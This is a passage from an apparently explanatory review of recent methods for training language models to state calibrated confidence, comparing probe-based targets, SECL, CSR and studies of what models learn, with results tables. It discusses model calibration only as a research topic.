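|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of the model's samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
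| Share of samples that gave the same answer | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

After recalibration on TriviaQA, the untrained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but 0.274 on the new tests. Training the model on the probe's scores generalized much better. The version trained on average scores had a Brier score of 0.141 on the new tests, better than the score of about 0.17 from always predicting each test's accuracy. This improvement is stronger evidence of useful confidence than a low ECE alone.

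Another method, ConfTuner, trains the final confidence directly with a Brier penalty. It had a slightly higher ECE on the new tests (0.125) but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.815. In 28% of the responses that also included a confidence in the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points.

Surprisingly, training on the probe's scores worked better than training on the observed success rates, even though the success rates were more accurate estimates of the model's chance of answering each training question correctly. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier for the model to learn because they come from its own hidden states. The success rates also depend on details that those states don't reflect, which the model can only memorize question by question. To test this, they kept the probe's ranking of the training responses but replaced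 its scores with the values of the success rates. The ECE on the new tests was 0.145, compared with 0.233 when the ranking came from the success rates and the values from the probe.

### Using the model's own judgment

CalibSFT, RLCR and the probe all require graded answers. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use P(True) as the target instead, and they train the model while it is answering questions. Their method, SECL, first corrects for a model's tendency to call any proposed answer true. It computes P(True) for the model's answer and for several alternatives, then compares them:

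Target = e^(P(True) of the answer / τ) / sum of the same expression over all the candidates

The constant τ controls how strongly the target responds to differences in P(True). When the spread of the model's token probabilities suggests that a new kind of question has arrived, SECL examines the next 50 questions. If the stated confidence and the target differ enough, it makes a small update towards the target.

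The researchers tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions: 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA. They also ran the four tests in reverse order:

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, SECL | ECE, SECL in reverse order | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
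| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78% in the original order, but only 16% to 60% in the reverse order. Ranking stayed poor and got worse for three of the four models. Brier scores ranged from 0.222 to 0.254, while always stating 50% confidence would give 0.25 on any test. SECL therefore mostly removed excess confidence without identifying the wrong answers.

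The formula for the target may be one reason. For Llama 3.2 3B, τ was 0.7, so with four answer options the target can't exceed 0.58, even if P(True) is 1 for the model's answer and 0 for the rest. The method also partly depends on earlier evidence about calibration, because Hedna and colleagues chose τ for each model family in preliminary runs and selected models whose corrected P(True) was better calibrated than their stated confidence. Qwen2.5 3B didn't meet that condition, and SECL didn't improve its calibration.

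### Using agreement as the target

Agreement among samples is another training target that requires no grades, but training on it can make a model overconfident. When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on agreement among ten samples instead of P(True), its ECE worsened from 0.170 before training to 0.432. In the probe study, training on agreement improved calibration, but less than training on the probe's scores did.

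Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead train the model so that agreement among its answers is a better sign of correctness, without training it to state a number. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each training question and adds a bonus to the usual reward for correctness. A right answer earns a bonus for matching the other samples, and a wrong one for differing from them.

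Suppose three samples are right, three give the same wrong answer, and the other two each give a different wrong answer. With equal weight on correctness and the bonus, the rewards are:

| Sample | Correctness | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 2/7 | 1.29 |
| Wrong, shared by three samples | 0 | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Wrong, given once | 0 | 7/7 | 1.00 |

Training therefore discourages repeated errors more than isolated ones. The reward for correctness is essential. With the bonus alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, because varied wrong answers received high rewards.

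The researchers trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, this time without the supporting paragraphs. They measured confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 samples, using the formula e^(−entropy). These are averages over HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions:

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CSR |
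|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

The comparison with RLCR isn't quite fair, because RLCR's confidence came from one response and CSR's from 16. Comparing CSR with the untrained models is more informative, since both used 16 samples. CSR helped most on the kind of question used in training. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.736 to 0.767 on NQ-Open.

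### What the models learn

A lower ECE doesn't show what a model's confidence is based on. To find out, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing any reasoning. A probe, trained together with a small set of extra weights in the model, produced the predictions.

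The researchers compared this prediction with two properties of the model's answer probabilities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Concentration is 1 minus the entropy of the options' probabilities, divided by the highest possible entropy. These examples have four options:

| Case | Right option | Other options | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
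| Sure and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| No preference | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation between the probe's prediction and accuracy was 0.73 on topics excluded from the training questions. But the prediction often correlated more strongly with concentration than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on new medical topics, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.81, respectively. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option.

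The result was different on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. There the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' predictions again followed concentration. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the prediction matched concentration instead of accuracy.

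One explanation is that a model can compute how concentrated its own answers are for any question, but has no similar access to the correct answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Position* that the grades needed for calibration training must come from outside the model. Training can teach a model which familiar kinds of question it gets wrong, but what it learns may not apply to other kinds. This fits the probe study's suggestion that models have to memorize part of their observed success rate.

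### Better calibration with the same blind spot

Concentration is closely related to agreement. If a model wrongly gives "Sydney" a 97% probability as the capital of Australia, about 97% of its sampled answers will be "Sydney", and a confidence based on concentration will also be high. Training would then make it possible to estimate agreement from one response instead of many, but it wouldn't help detect the errors that agreement misses.

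This is compatible with the improvements on unfamiliar tests. Suppose that half of a model's answers are firm, meaning that it would give the same answer in every sample, and the other half vary. On the training questions, 80% of the firm answers and 40% of the others are right. The model learns to state 80% and 40%, which is perfectly calibrated. On a new test, only 50% of the firm answers are right, and still 40% of the others:

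| Method and test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| States 80% or 40%, training questions | 0 | 0.71 |
| States 80% or 40%, new test | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Always states 100%, new test | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Training has removed most of the calibration error on the new test, yet the model still states 80% confidence in every firm mistake. RLCR's results are similar, since its ECE on unfamiliar tests is much lower than the correctness reward's but still large. This similarity doesn't prove that RLCR relies on concentration, because RLCR models state confidence after reasoning and often on open-ended questions, while Yax and colleagues studied predictions made before a multiple-choice answer. A direct test would measure an RLCR model's confidence in errors it repeats in every sample.

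The probe study comes closest to such a test. Its probe contained information that agreement lacked, but this was clearest for answers that deserved more confidence than agreement gave them. On 13.4% of questions, the probe's average score was far above agreement, which understated accuracy by 0.38. Confident errors were harder to detect. When Qwen3 14B chose the same wrong option on an MMLU question however the researchers ordered the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67. All the confidence scores they compared, including those from the trained models, averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.
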